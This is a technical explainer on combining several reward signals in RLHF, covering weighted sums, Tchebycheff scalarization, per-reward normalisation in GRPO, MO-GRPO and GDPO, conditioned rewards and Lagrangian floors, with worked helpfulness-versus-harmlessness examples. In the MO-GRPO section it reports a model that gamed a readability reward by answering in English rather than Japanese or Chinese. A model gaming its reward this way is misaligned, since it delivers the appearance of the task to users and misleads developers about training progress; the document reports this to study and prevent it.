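Zhong and colleagues report that the fronts they measured, with up to ten objectives, were convex, as their theory predicts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they trained mainly with weighted sums. Such training misses any non-convex part of a front, so the measured front would tend to look convex even if the true one were not.

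Flat fronts cause a different problem. In the example, A, B and every mixture of the two have a weighted sum of 0.5 at equal weights. Without a KL penalty, the objective doesn't determine which mixture training produces. At a weight of 0.51 on harmlessness, the best policy always refuses, and at 0.49 it always gives the full list. Qiu and colleagues use a similar example, with two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), to argue that weighted sums give users poor control even when the sums can reach the whole front.

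A weak KL penalty smooths the jump only slightly. At β = 0.001, moving the weight on harmlessness from 0.500 to 0.501 raises the probability of a refusal from 50% to 88%. Bai and colleagues used this value of β, but their rewards had a different scale, so these probabilities illustrate the formula rather than their model's behavior.

On fronts that are not flat, evenly spaced weights can also produce very unevenly spaced outcomes, a finding that Lee and colleagues cite from Das and Dennis (1997). Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may not get the intended behaviour by entering weights of 0.75 and 0.25. In the hunting example without a penalty, those weights produce the full list every time, with a harmlessness score of zero.

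Kim and colleagues respond by offering users a small set of models to compare. Their algorithm, PALM, uses the fact that a model trained for one set of weights is often nearly optimal for many others. It trains new models only where the existing ones might fall short, then removes redundant ones, so that every set of weights has at least one model within a chosen tolerance. However, PALM measures closeness by the weighted sum. With a weight of 0.51 on harmlessness, the refusal (A) scores 0.51 and the full list (B) scores 0.49, so a 5% tolerance would accept the full list for a user whose weights select the refusal. Looking at actual responses, as Kim and colleagues recommend, would reveal the difference.

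### Average rewards or acceptable responses

The mixture of A and B has better averages than C, but every response it gives fails completely on one aim, so someone running a homework service might prefer C. Suppose this person judges a response by its worse score, u(r) = min(r₁, r₂). Which option has higher utility then depends on whether u is applied to each response before averaging or to the average scores.

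| Policy | Average scores | Utility of the average | Average utility of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Half A, half B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A weighted sum hides this distinction because the two columns are always equal for a linear utility. For other utilities, reinforcement learning researchers distinguish scalarised expected returns (SER), which apply the utility to the average outcome, from expected scalarised returns (ESR), which apply the utility to each outcome and then average the results.

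*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy earns on average 50% more than another on both objectives, yet has zero utility in every episode. The survey recommends averaging the rewards before computing utility when the same user relies on a policy many times and the rewards accumulate. When each episode serves a different user, or the policy will run only a few times, it recommends computing utility for each episode separately. Many chatbot responses fit the second case, because a user who gets a useless refusal gains nothing from a detailed answer given to someone else.

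Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, argue that multi-objective reinforcement learning has largely overlooked users whose utility comes from a single run of a policy. For these users, a Pareto front of averages can exclude the best option, as it excludes C here. Hayes and colleagues instead compare policies by their whole distributions of outcomes. They start from first-order stochastic dominance. With a single reward, one policy dominates another in this sense if it is at least as likely to exceed every reward level and more likely to exceed some.

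*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes applying utility to the total reward of a whole run from applying it to the reward at each step. In a conversation, this choice can change which model is preferred. Over ten similar questions, a model that alternates between A and B collects a total of (5, 5), while one that always gives C collects (4, 4). If the user judges each model by its worse total, alternating wins by 5 to 4. If the user judges each reply by its worse score and adds up the results, C wins by 4 to 0. The paper recommends the per-step version when a dangerous or undesirable combination matters at the moment it occurs, which would suit a service that can't let a single harmful reply through.

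When utility applies to each response, a mixture's utility is the average of its responses' utilities, so randomising cannot improve on the best single response. The developer can therefore treat min(r₁, r₂) as a single reward and use ordinary RLHF. With the same uniform starting model and β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy gives C a probability of about 96%. Thresholds and products of scores can also replace the sum in this way.

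### Tchebycheff scalarization

Taking the minimum of the scores leaves no room for preference weights. Tchebycheff scalarization adds them by measuring how far each score falls short of an ideal point z, usually the best attainable score on each aim. It selects the response that minimizes the largest weighted shortfall:

max over aims i of wᵢ (zᵢ − rᵢ).

In the hunting example, z is (1, 1). At equal weights, A's weighted shortfalls are 0 on harmlessness and 0.5 on helpfulness, so its largest is 0.5. B's largest is also 0.5. C falls 0.6 short on both aims, which the weights reduce to 0.3, so Tchebycheff scalarization selects C. It selects C for any weight on harmlessness between 0.375 and 0.625, and A or B outside that range.

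*Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) treats the weighted sum and the Tchebycheff rule as the two ends of one family of rules. Each rule combines the weighted shortfalls with a p-norm, which raises each one to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root. At p = 1 this ranks responses as a weighted sum does, and as p grows it approaches the Tchebycheff rule. C already ranks first at p = 2, with a combined shortfall of 0.42 against 0.5 for A and B, so a developer can favour balanced responses without considering only the worst aim.

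As with other utilities, it matters whether the Tchebycheff rule is applied before or after averaging. Zhong and colleagues apply it to average rewards in their general formulation, but to each response in their version for RLHF. In the example, applying the rule to each response selects C, while applying it to average rewards selects the even mixture of A and B, whose largest weighted shortfall is 0.25.

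The version for averages removes the jumps on a flat front. If the weight on harmlessness is w, the best policy gives A with probability w and B otherwise, so moving the weight from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the probability of A by one percentage point. Qiu and colleagues prefer Tchebycheff scalarization because it gives this kind of control. Their algorithm keeps a set of temporary weights, shifts them towards the aim with the largest weighted shortfall, and updates the policy on the resulting weighted sum. It also trains an auxiliary policy for each aim to estimate the best attainable score. In their theory, halving the error takes roughly four times as many samples. This guarantee covers finite problems with randomised policies, not the training of a large neural network.

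Tchebycheff scalarization has weaknesses of its own. Because only the largest shortfall counts, at equal weights it can't distinguish C from a response that scores (0.4, 0.5), which is just as harmless and more helpful. The maximum also has sharp corners where its gradient is undefined, which slows optimization. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) proposes a smooth approximation,

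μ log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ (zᵢ − rᵢ) / μ),

where a smaller μ brings it closer to the original. At μ = 0.1 it gives C 0.37 and the more helpful response 0.35, so it correctly prefers the latter. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning agents that take preferences as an input, the smooth version was the most robust of the rules tried on highly non-convex fronts. The measure was hypervolume, the volume of reward space that a method's outcomes dominate. The benchmark does not involve language models.

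The ideal point is harder to set in RLHF, where nobody knows the highest score a reward model might give. Zhong and colleagues therefore found Tchebycheff scalarization less suitable for RLHF than for DPO, whose objective has a known best possible value of zero. The experiments in *GraphAllocBench* used a moving estimate of the ideal point. Tchebycheff scalarization also compares shortfalls directly, so it depends on the scale of the rewards as much as a weighted sum does.

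## Putting reward scores on a common scale

A weighted sum of rewards is meaningful only if one point means the same on every objective. Separately built rewards rarely meet this condition, because their zero points and spreads are arbitrary results of training or programming choices.

Shirali and colleagues showed that the arbitrary zero point of a learned reward can change the outcome of max-min training. It has no such effect in a weighted sum, because adding a constant to every score for one aim leaves the order of the responses unchanged.

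Differences in spread cause more trouble. A one-point lead on a Bradley–Terry score reflects how reliably annotators prefer the higher-scoring response, not how much the objective matters. Easy comparisons widen the spread of scores, and so does the overconfidence that Zeng and colleagues found in reward models trained on mixed data. When a program computes the score, the programmer chooses its range.

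Rewards scaled to the same range can still have different spreads. If a pass/fail reward is 1 for a fraction p of responses and 0 for the rest, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 when half the responses pass and about 0.1 when 99% do.

### The effective weight of an aim

Suppose a user gives helpfulness a weight of 0.2 and harmlessness a weight of 0.8, and the scores have standard deviations of 4 and 0.5 respectively. A response that is one standard deviation better on helpfulness gains 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 in the weighted sum, while one that is one standard deviation better on harmlessness gains 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Helpfulness therefore has twice as much influence as harmlessness, although the user gave it a quarter as much weight.

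The general rule follows from the correlation between each reward and the sum. Let S = w₁r₁ + … + w_M r_M, and let σᵢ be the standard deviation of rᵢ. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the covariance of S with rᵢ is wᵢσᵢ². Dividing by both standard deviations gives

corr(S, rᵢ) = wᵢσᵢ / σ_S.

The denominator σ_S is the same for every aim, so an aim's influence is proportional to wᵢσᵢ. Dividing wᵢσᵢ by its total over all aims gives the aim's effective weight, wᵢσᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼσⱼ. In the example, the sum correlates at 0.89 with helpfulness and 0.45 with harmlessness. To give harmlessness 80% of the influence, the developer would have to enter weights of about 0.03 for helpfulness and 0.97 for harmlessness.

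Conflict between the aims makes the imbalance worse. When rewards are correlated, the numerator becomes wᵢσᵢ plus ρᵢⱼwⱼσⱼ for every other aim j, where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between rewards i and j. If helpfulness and harmlessness have a correlation of −0.5, the numerator for harmlessness is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0. The sum is then uncorrelated with the harmlessness reward, and if the conflict were stronger, training on the sum would tend to make the model more harmful.

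### How the spread enters GRPO

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. GRPO does without PPO's value model by generating a group of responses to the same prompt and comparing them with each other. With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them up and compute each response's advantage as

A = (total reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

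Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Subtracting the group mean removes differences in average score between prompts, so only the differences among responses to the same prompt matter. A harmlessness model might score every recipe far above every weapon design but give two answers to the same question about weapons nearly equal scores.

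The table shows four invented responses to one prompt, using the weights and standard deviations from the earlier example. In the last column, each reward is divided by its own standard deviation before weighting.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum | GRPO advantage | Advantage with each reward scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and safe | 4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.34 | 1.0 |
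| Helpful but harmful | 4 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | −0.6 |
| Refusal | −4 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.45 | 0.6 |
| Useless and harmful | −4 | −0.5 | −1.2 | −1.34 | −1.0 |

For a user who put 80% of the weight on harmlessness, GRPO encourages the harmful answer and discourages the refusal. Dividing by the standard deviation of the total reward doesn't help, because it rescales both rewards by the same factor. Scaling each reward separately reverses the order of the two middle responses.

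### MO-GRPO

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved that GRPO's advantage favours rewards with a high variance. For an unweighted sum and a very large group, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the total and Xᵢ is the sum of the reward's covariances with the others. This is the effective-weight formula with all weights equal to one. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, it gives 0.20 and 0.98.

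Their method, MO-GRPO, replaces the advantage with a sum of separately normalised rewards:

A = Σᵢ (rᵢ − group mean of rᵢ) / (group standard deviation of rᵢ).

With K uncorrelated rewards, each reward now has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, which is 0.71 when K = 2. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the advantage, so developers can use ready-made reward models without tuning their scales.

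Ichihara and colleagues first tested this on an artificial problem with 50 possible actions. They used three rewards, each equal to an action's true value plus noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. They also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second to create a conflict. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. The set-up suits MO-GRPO because the reward with the smallest spread is also the most accurate. Giving the rewards equal influence would have been a drawback if the one with the smallest spread had been mostly noise.

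A translation test is closer to ordinary use. Three language models, each with about 3 billion parameters, learned to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The accuracy reward was BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference translation. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, compared the results with the original model's translations. The table gives the figures for Llama-3.2-3B. "Dr. GRPO" here means GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

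| Method | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The readability score penalised difficult Japanese words, and the model trained with GRPO learned to avoid them by answering in English. One such answer scored 0.99 for readability. The same thing happened in translation into Chinese, where 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% for the original model and 5.6% for MO-GRPO.

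Most of this gap disappeared when Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for text in the wrong language to the reward. GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2%, and its win rate rose to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. Scaling had limited the damage from a faulty reward, so it mattered much less once the reward was fixed.

Giving opposed rewards equal influence can leave a model almost unchanged. In their third experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained models to follow instructions with two such rewards, one from a reward model that tends to favour long answers and one for staying close to a reference length. With the Qwen model, GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to where it started. They regard this as the right outcome when both aims matter, but a developer who hoped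 for improvement might think the training achieved very little.

### GDPO step by step

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, arrived at nearly the same method at NVIDIA. Group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO) computes the advantage in three steps:

1. For each prompt and each reward, subtract the group mean and divide by the group standard deviation.
2. Multiply the normalised rewards by their weights and add them up for each response.
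3. Subtract the mean of these totals over the whole training batch and divide by their standard deviation.

With equal weights, the first two steps are MO-GRPO. The third keeps the size of the updates stable as developers add rewards, and Liu and colleagues found that runs without it occasionally failed to converge. It cannot change the balance between the aims, because it divides every total in the batch by the same number. (The mean it subtracts is already zero, since each group's normalised scores average zero.)

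Liu and colleagues justify GDPO by arguing that GRPO loses information. Their example has two responses to a prompt and two pass/fail rewards, so each response has a total reward of 0, 1 or 2. The table lists the advantages of the worse and the better response, calculated without GDPO's third step.

| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without the standard deviation | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
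| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GRPO gives a response that wins on both rewards the same advantage as one that wins on a single reward. GDPO gives the response that wins on both twice the advantage, as does GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. But when Liu and colleagues counted the distinct advantages in larger groups and with more rewards, they found that GDPO preserves many more of them.

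*BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that normalising each reward separately can give different advantages to two responses with the same weighted sum. The extra distinctions are an improvement if the raw sum was badly scaled, but not if the weights and units already expressed what the user wanted, since the two responses should then receive the same advantage.

The GDPO paper also overstates what one of its examples shows. Three responses score r₁ = (1, 1, 0) and r₂ = (0, 0, 1), so each has a total of 1 and GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. The text states that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but the normalised scores are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which cancel exactly under equal weights. The same happens whenever two rewards add up to a constant, because one falls by as much as the other rises and their spreads are equal.

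Three rewards can produce the effect the paper describes. With four responses and rewards of (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), every total is again 1, but GDPO gives the first two responses −0.13 and the last two 0.13. The last two score higher because each passed a test that only one response in four passed.

For any one prompt, GDPO acts like a weighted sum of the rewards with weights wᵢ/σᵢ. Because σᵢ, the standard deviation of reward i across the sampled responses, differs from prompt to prompt, the model no longer maximizes one fixed trade-off. If one response out of sixteen fails a harmlessness check, its normalised score is −3.9, whereas if half of them fail, each failure scores −1. A developer may welcome this extra pressure against rare failures.

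### Results for tool calling and mathematics

Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 1 if the output had the required structure and 0 otherwise. Each run lasted 100 steps, with four responses per question. The table gives averages over five runs for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, tested on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

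| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

On the model with 3 billion parameters, GDPO's lead shrank to 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

The 0% is the most striking result, since even the untrained model sometimes got the format right. Unequal ranges can't fully explain it, because standard GRPO learned the format from the same two rewards. The balance between prompts likely contributed. When the responses to a prompt differ only in format, dividing by the standard deviation turns that small difference into a full-sized update. Without the division, such prompts have little effect on training compared with those where correctness varies by several points.

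Dropping the standard deviation sometimes works, however. In the translation tests of Ichihara and colleagues, it gave a higher win rate than standard GRPO in four of the five combinations of model and language. Liu and colleagues themselves mention that DeepSeek-V3.2, a released model trained with several kinds of reward, uses GRPO without the standard deviation term.

Their mathematics experiments used two pass/fail rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Training lasted 500 steps with 16 responses per problem. The largest differences appeared on AIME, a competition for strong school students.

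| Model | Measure on AIME | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the length limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GRPO and GDPO both made the answers much shorter but somewhat less accurate, and GDPO lost less accuracy. Its largest advantage over GRPO was 6.3 points. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, although averaging 16 answers per problem reduces the noise.

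The paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO holds for length but not for accuracy. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO had fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, tied in one and less accurate in four. With DeepSeek-R1-7B, GRPO was ahead on MATH (94.1% to 93.9%) and Olympiad Bench (60.2% to 59.7%). With Qwen3-4B, it was ahead on AMC (85.2% to 84.3%) and Minerva (52.4% to 51.9%). These differences are small, as are several of those in GDPO's favor.

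The results on coding were similar. With rewards for passing tests, brevity and bug-free code, the two methods had nearly equal pass rates on four benchmarks, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers on all four. Liu and colleagues also tried changing the reward weights and giving the length reward only for correct answers. These changes address the rewards' relative priority rather than their scale.

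### When normalisation amplifies noise

Dividing by the group standard deviation discards the size of the difference between responses. Two responses that score 0 and 1 have normalised scores of −0.71 and 0.71, and so do two that score 0.500 and 0.501. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, normalisation preserves only the sign of the difference.

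GRPO has this weakness too, but it affects GDPO more. Suppose response A is wrong and response B is right, so they score 0 and 1 for correctness. A reward model for style gives them 0.501 and 0.500, a meaningless difference. GRPO adds the scores, gets 0.501 and 1.500, and strongly favours B. GDPO normalises each reward first, which makes A's trivial lead in style as large as B's lead in correctness. At equal weights the two leads cancel, and neither response gets an update.

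*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language-model agents, gives a lower bound on the noise that this division adds to the update from a prompt. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards, so if the noise in the rewards stays the same, halving their standard deviation makes the bound four times as large.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a reward for correct answers that shrinks slightly with every token of reasoning. Without this length discount, GRPO makes no update when all the answers to a problem are correct, because they all score the same. With the discount, the scores differ by tiny amounts, and dividing by their standard deviation turns these differences into advantages as large as those for a problem where some answers are wrong. Training then focuses on shortening answers to easy problems rather than on solving hard ones. The remedy was to remove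 the division.

Developers can also add a small constant ε to each standard deviation. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken et al., 2026) uses this method for rewards that hardly vary within a group. It only works if ε is large compared with meaningless differences in score. With ε = 0.000001, the scores 0.500 and 0.501 still normalise to about ±0.71. With ε = 0.01, they normalise to about ±0.05, while 0 and 1 still normalise to about ±0.70. The right size depends on the units of each reward, so using a single ε for all of them brings back part of the scaling problem.

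Pass/fail rewards are mostly safe from this kind of noise because responses with the same outcome tie exactly. Learned reward models return continuous scores, which almost never tie. Liu and colleagues tested GDPO with rewards that a program can check, so their results are limited evidence of how it would handle two learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The translation experiments with MO-GRPO come closer to that case, since BLEURT is a learned score.

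### Later tests of GDPO

Several research groups adopted GDPO during 2026, but few compared it with GRPO under the same conditions. Chen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about images through short summaries of the relevant objects and relations, and reported about 2% higher average accuracy with GDPO than with GRPO. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used GDPO for image generation because the reward with the highest variance dominated the total. Training on only faithfulness to the prompt or only visual appeal made the other worse, while GDPO improved both.

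In *Decomposer*, Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn music files into readable code, weighting faithfulness at 1.0 and readability at 0.5. When they raised the readability weight, the code became more readable and less faithful, as expected. They did not report whether GRPO would have done worse.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results from an independent comparison in *CorrGRPO*. They trained coding models on seven rewards and averaged the share of problems solved across four benchmarks.

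| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3 billion | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO matched GRPO on the three smaller models and beat it by 1.6 points on the largest. CorrGRPO, the paper's own method, scored highest at every size.

CorrGRPO changes only the number that GRPO divides by. The variance of the total reward is the sum of the variances of all the rewards and the covariances between them, so a reward with a large spread can dominate the sum. In an example from Hu and colleagues, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of it. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which have no units. Updates are then smaller on prompts where the rewards rise and fall together and larger on prompts where they conflict.

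CorrGRPO still adds the raw rewards without putting them on a common scale, so in the earlier table it would still encourage the harmful answer and discourage the refusal. Multiplying every reward by ten would also multiply every advantage by ten. CorrGRPO suits developers who have already chosen sensible units and weights, as Hu and colleagues had for their coding rewards.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs on one or a few GPUs, devotes a chapter to GDPO as an idea that failed. Small runs by one practitioner are weak evidence against a method, but equal influence can be the wrong goal. If a developer adds four minor rewards to a correctness reward and normalises all five with equal weights, correctness has only a fifth of the effective weight.

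### Choosing a way to scale

Scaling methods differ in what a developer must know beforehand and in what they discard.

| Method | What it needs | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed z-scores: subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation measured once | A sample of responses typical of those in training | The original units |
| Group z-scores, as in MO-GRPO and GDPO | Several responses to each prompt | The units, and how far apart the responses to each prompt were |
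| Min–max scaling: map the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1 | Known limits, or a sample without freak scores | The units |
| Ranks: replace each score with its position | Several responses to compare | The units and the sizes of all gaps |

Four invented scores, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 5.0, show how the methods differ. Their z-scores are −0.63, −0.58, −0.53 and 1.73. Min–max scaling gives 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 1, and ranks on a scale from 0 to 1 give 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Ranks limit the damage best if the 5.0 is a reward model error, but if the response is outstanding, ranks discard how much better it is. Ranks also give the step from 0.2 to 0.3 the same size as the step from 0.4 to 5.0, so they amplify noise among near-ties much as group z-scores do.

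For rewards with fixed limits, min–max scaling can use those limits to give every reward the same range, but the spread of scores within that range can still differ. If nearly all responses score between 0.9 and 1.0 for format, the scaled format reward will have little influence next to a correctness reward that uses the whole range. Learned rewards usually have no fixed limits, so their scaled values depend on the most extreme scores in the sample.

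Fixed z-scores mostly avoid the noise problem, because a gap of 0.001 stays tiny when divided by a standard deviation measured over many prompts. Ichihara and colleagues tried this for translation, estimating each reward's mean and variance on an earlier dataset. It prevented the one-sided optimization seen with GRPO and did only slightly worse than MO-GRPO, so they concluded that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group. They also warn that the statistics differ between kinds of text, which can make training unstable. A reward's spread also changes during training. Once almost every response meets a length limit, for example, the old standard deviation no longer describes that reward.

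Every method that removes the rewards' units also removes any priority the developer expressed through their sizes. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, gave their search agent up to 1 point for a correct answer and bonuses of 0.1 for sending several queries and for collecting the right evidence. They trained it with GDPO. After normalisation, a bonus of 0.1 has the same effect as one of 10, so only the separate weights can limit its influence. A developer who moves from GRPO to GDPO therefore has to express any deliberate differences in reward size as weights.

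Fixed z-scores are a sensible starting point for continuous scores from learned reward models, with the means and standard deviations re-estimated when the spreads change. Group z-scores suit rewards that a program can check exactly, or prompts so varied that no single standard deviation fits them. In either case, the developer should apply the preference weights after scaling. Equal weights make sense only if the aims matter equally and their rewards are about equally reliable. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in MO-GRPO.

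### Checking for scale imbalance

A developer can find most scale problems with a small sample before training and a few extra measurements during it.

1. Generate about eight responses to each of a few hundred typical prompts with the starting model, and score them on every aim.
2. Calculate each reward's standard deviation among responses to the same prompt, then average over prompts. The spread over the whole sample can mislead, because it includes differences between prompts that GRPO removes.
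3. Multiply these figures by the preference weights to get the effective weights, and compare them with the intended ones. Since the aims may conflict, also calculate the correlation of each reward with the advantage. A value near zero or below means that training will ignore that aim or work against it.
4. Estimate the noise in each learned reward by scoring pairs of responses that differ only in trivial wording. If the usual spread within a group is no larger than these differences, don't normalise that reward by group.
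5. During training, record each reward's mean, its spread within groups and its correlation with the advantage, along with the share of prompts on which it hardly varies. Recalculate the effective weights when a spread changes markedly.
6. If one reward climbs while another stalls or falls, read some of the responses and score them with a measure that training doesn't use. The readability score in the translation experiment looked excellent, but anyone reading the output would have noticed that it was in English.

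## Setting priorities that weights do not enforce

Putting rewards on a common scale gives each aim a similar influence on the updates, but the model may still progress much faster on one than on another. Most models learn to write shorter answers more easily than they learn to solve harder problems. When two aims differ this much, a lower weight on the easy one may have little effect. Developers who need a firm priority can instead change the rule that combines the rewards.

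### When one aim is easier than another

Liu and colleagues ran mathematics experiments that rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. On DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, GRPO and GDPO both reached the full score for length within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while correctness fell. GDPO then recovered the lost correctness and kept improving. Under GRPO, correctness began to decline again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses grew sharply.

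To see whether weights could correct this, Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers that exceeded the length limit by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 made overlong answers clearly more common, on AIME under both methods and on the easier MATH benchmark under GDPO.

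An invented example shows how this can happen. A model writes 16 answers to a hard problem. Two are correct but too long, eight are wrong and short, and six are wrong and too long. The table gives their GDPO advantages before the final batch step.

| Answer | Length weight 1 | Length weight 0.5 | Length weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, too long | 1.65 | 2.15 | 2.40 |
| Wrong, short | 0.62 | 0.12 | −0.13 |
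| Wrong, too long | −1.38 | −0.88 | −0.63 |

With a weight of 0.5 on the length reward, training still encourages short wrong answers, though less strongly. It discourages them only at weights below about 0.38. If all 16 answers are wrong, the weight has no effect under GRPO, because it cancels when GRPO divides the weighted length reward by its standard deviation.

### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

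Liu and colleagues next tried a conditioned reward, which counts an easy aim only when a harder one reaches a threshold. In their version, an answer earns the length reward only if it is correct and short enough.

With separate rewards for correctness and brevity, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both score 1. The conditioned reward counts brevity only when the answer is correct, so a wrong answer scores 0, a long correct answer 1 and a short correct answer 2. A wrong answer can therefore never score as high as a correct one. In the invented example, no answer is both short and correct, so training rewards only correctness.

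The table shows accuracy and the share of over-length answers for DeepSeek-R1-7B.

| Benchmark | GRPO, plain | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, plain | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| Olympiad Bench | 60.2%, 1.1% | 59.1%, 10.3% | 59.7%, 0.4% | 60.8%, 6.2% |
| AMC | 83.8%, 0.6% | 82.9%, 8.6% | 84.0%, 0.3% | 85.9%, 3.8% |
| Minerva | 53.2%, 0.2% | 53.2%, 2.5% | 53.8%, 0.1% | 53.4%, 1.0% |
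| MATH | 94.1%, 0.5% | 93.2%, 2.7% | 93.9%, 0.1% | 93.9%, 1.4% |

Conditioning raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME by 4.6 points, taking it above the untrained model's 55.4%. It also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%, though this was still far lower than before training. GRPO gained only 3.1 points on AIME, and 29.2% of its answers ran over the limit. On the other four benchmarks, GRPO's accuracy fell or stayed the same. The evidence for conditioning therefore comes mainly from GDPO and from the hardest problems.

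Conditioning also made the weights more useful. Lowering the weight on the conditioned length reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers on both AIME and MATH.

The drawback is that the model learns the conditioned aim later, and mostly on problems it can already solve. On a problem it always gets wrong, a shorter answer earns no extra reward. This probably explains why long answers remained most common on AIME.

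### Floors instead of weights

A developer can also maximize one aim while requiring a minimum, or floor, on the others. With a floor b on average harmlessness, the usual method maximizes

average helpfulness + λ × (average harmlessness − b).

The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. Training raises it when harmlessness is below the floor and lowers it toward zero when harmlessness is above.

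For any fixed λ, the constrained objective is a weighted sum that gives harmlessness a share of λ / (1 + λ), or 75% when λ is 3. The developer sets a floor for average harmlessness, and training adjusts λ to meet it. This helps when the Pareto front is flat, because a tiny change in a fixed weight can then switch a model from always answering to always refusing. If a refusal scores 1 for harmlessness and a full answer scores 0, a floor of 0.7 leads the model to refuse 70% of the time.

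The other 30% of responses still score zero for harmlessness, because the floor applies only to the average. The floor also has to be attainable. If no model can meet it, λ keeps growing until helpfulness hardly counts.

In 2023, Safe RLHF applied this approach to language models. It learns a reward from human judgements of helpfulness and a cost from separate judgements of harmfulness, and adjusts the balance between the two during training.

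*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) warns that Lagrangian methods in reinforcement learning often satisfy their constraints only weakly or oscillate. Oscillation can arise because λ reacts to past results. λ keeps rising until the model meets the floor, and by then λ may be too high. If so, the model becomes overcautious, λ falls, and harmful responses return.

### MOPO

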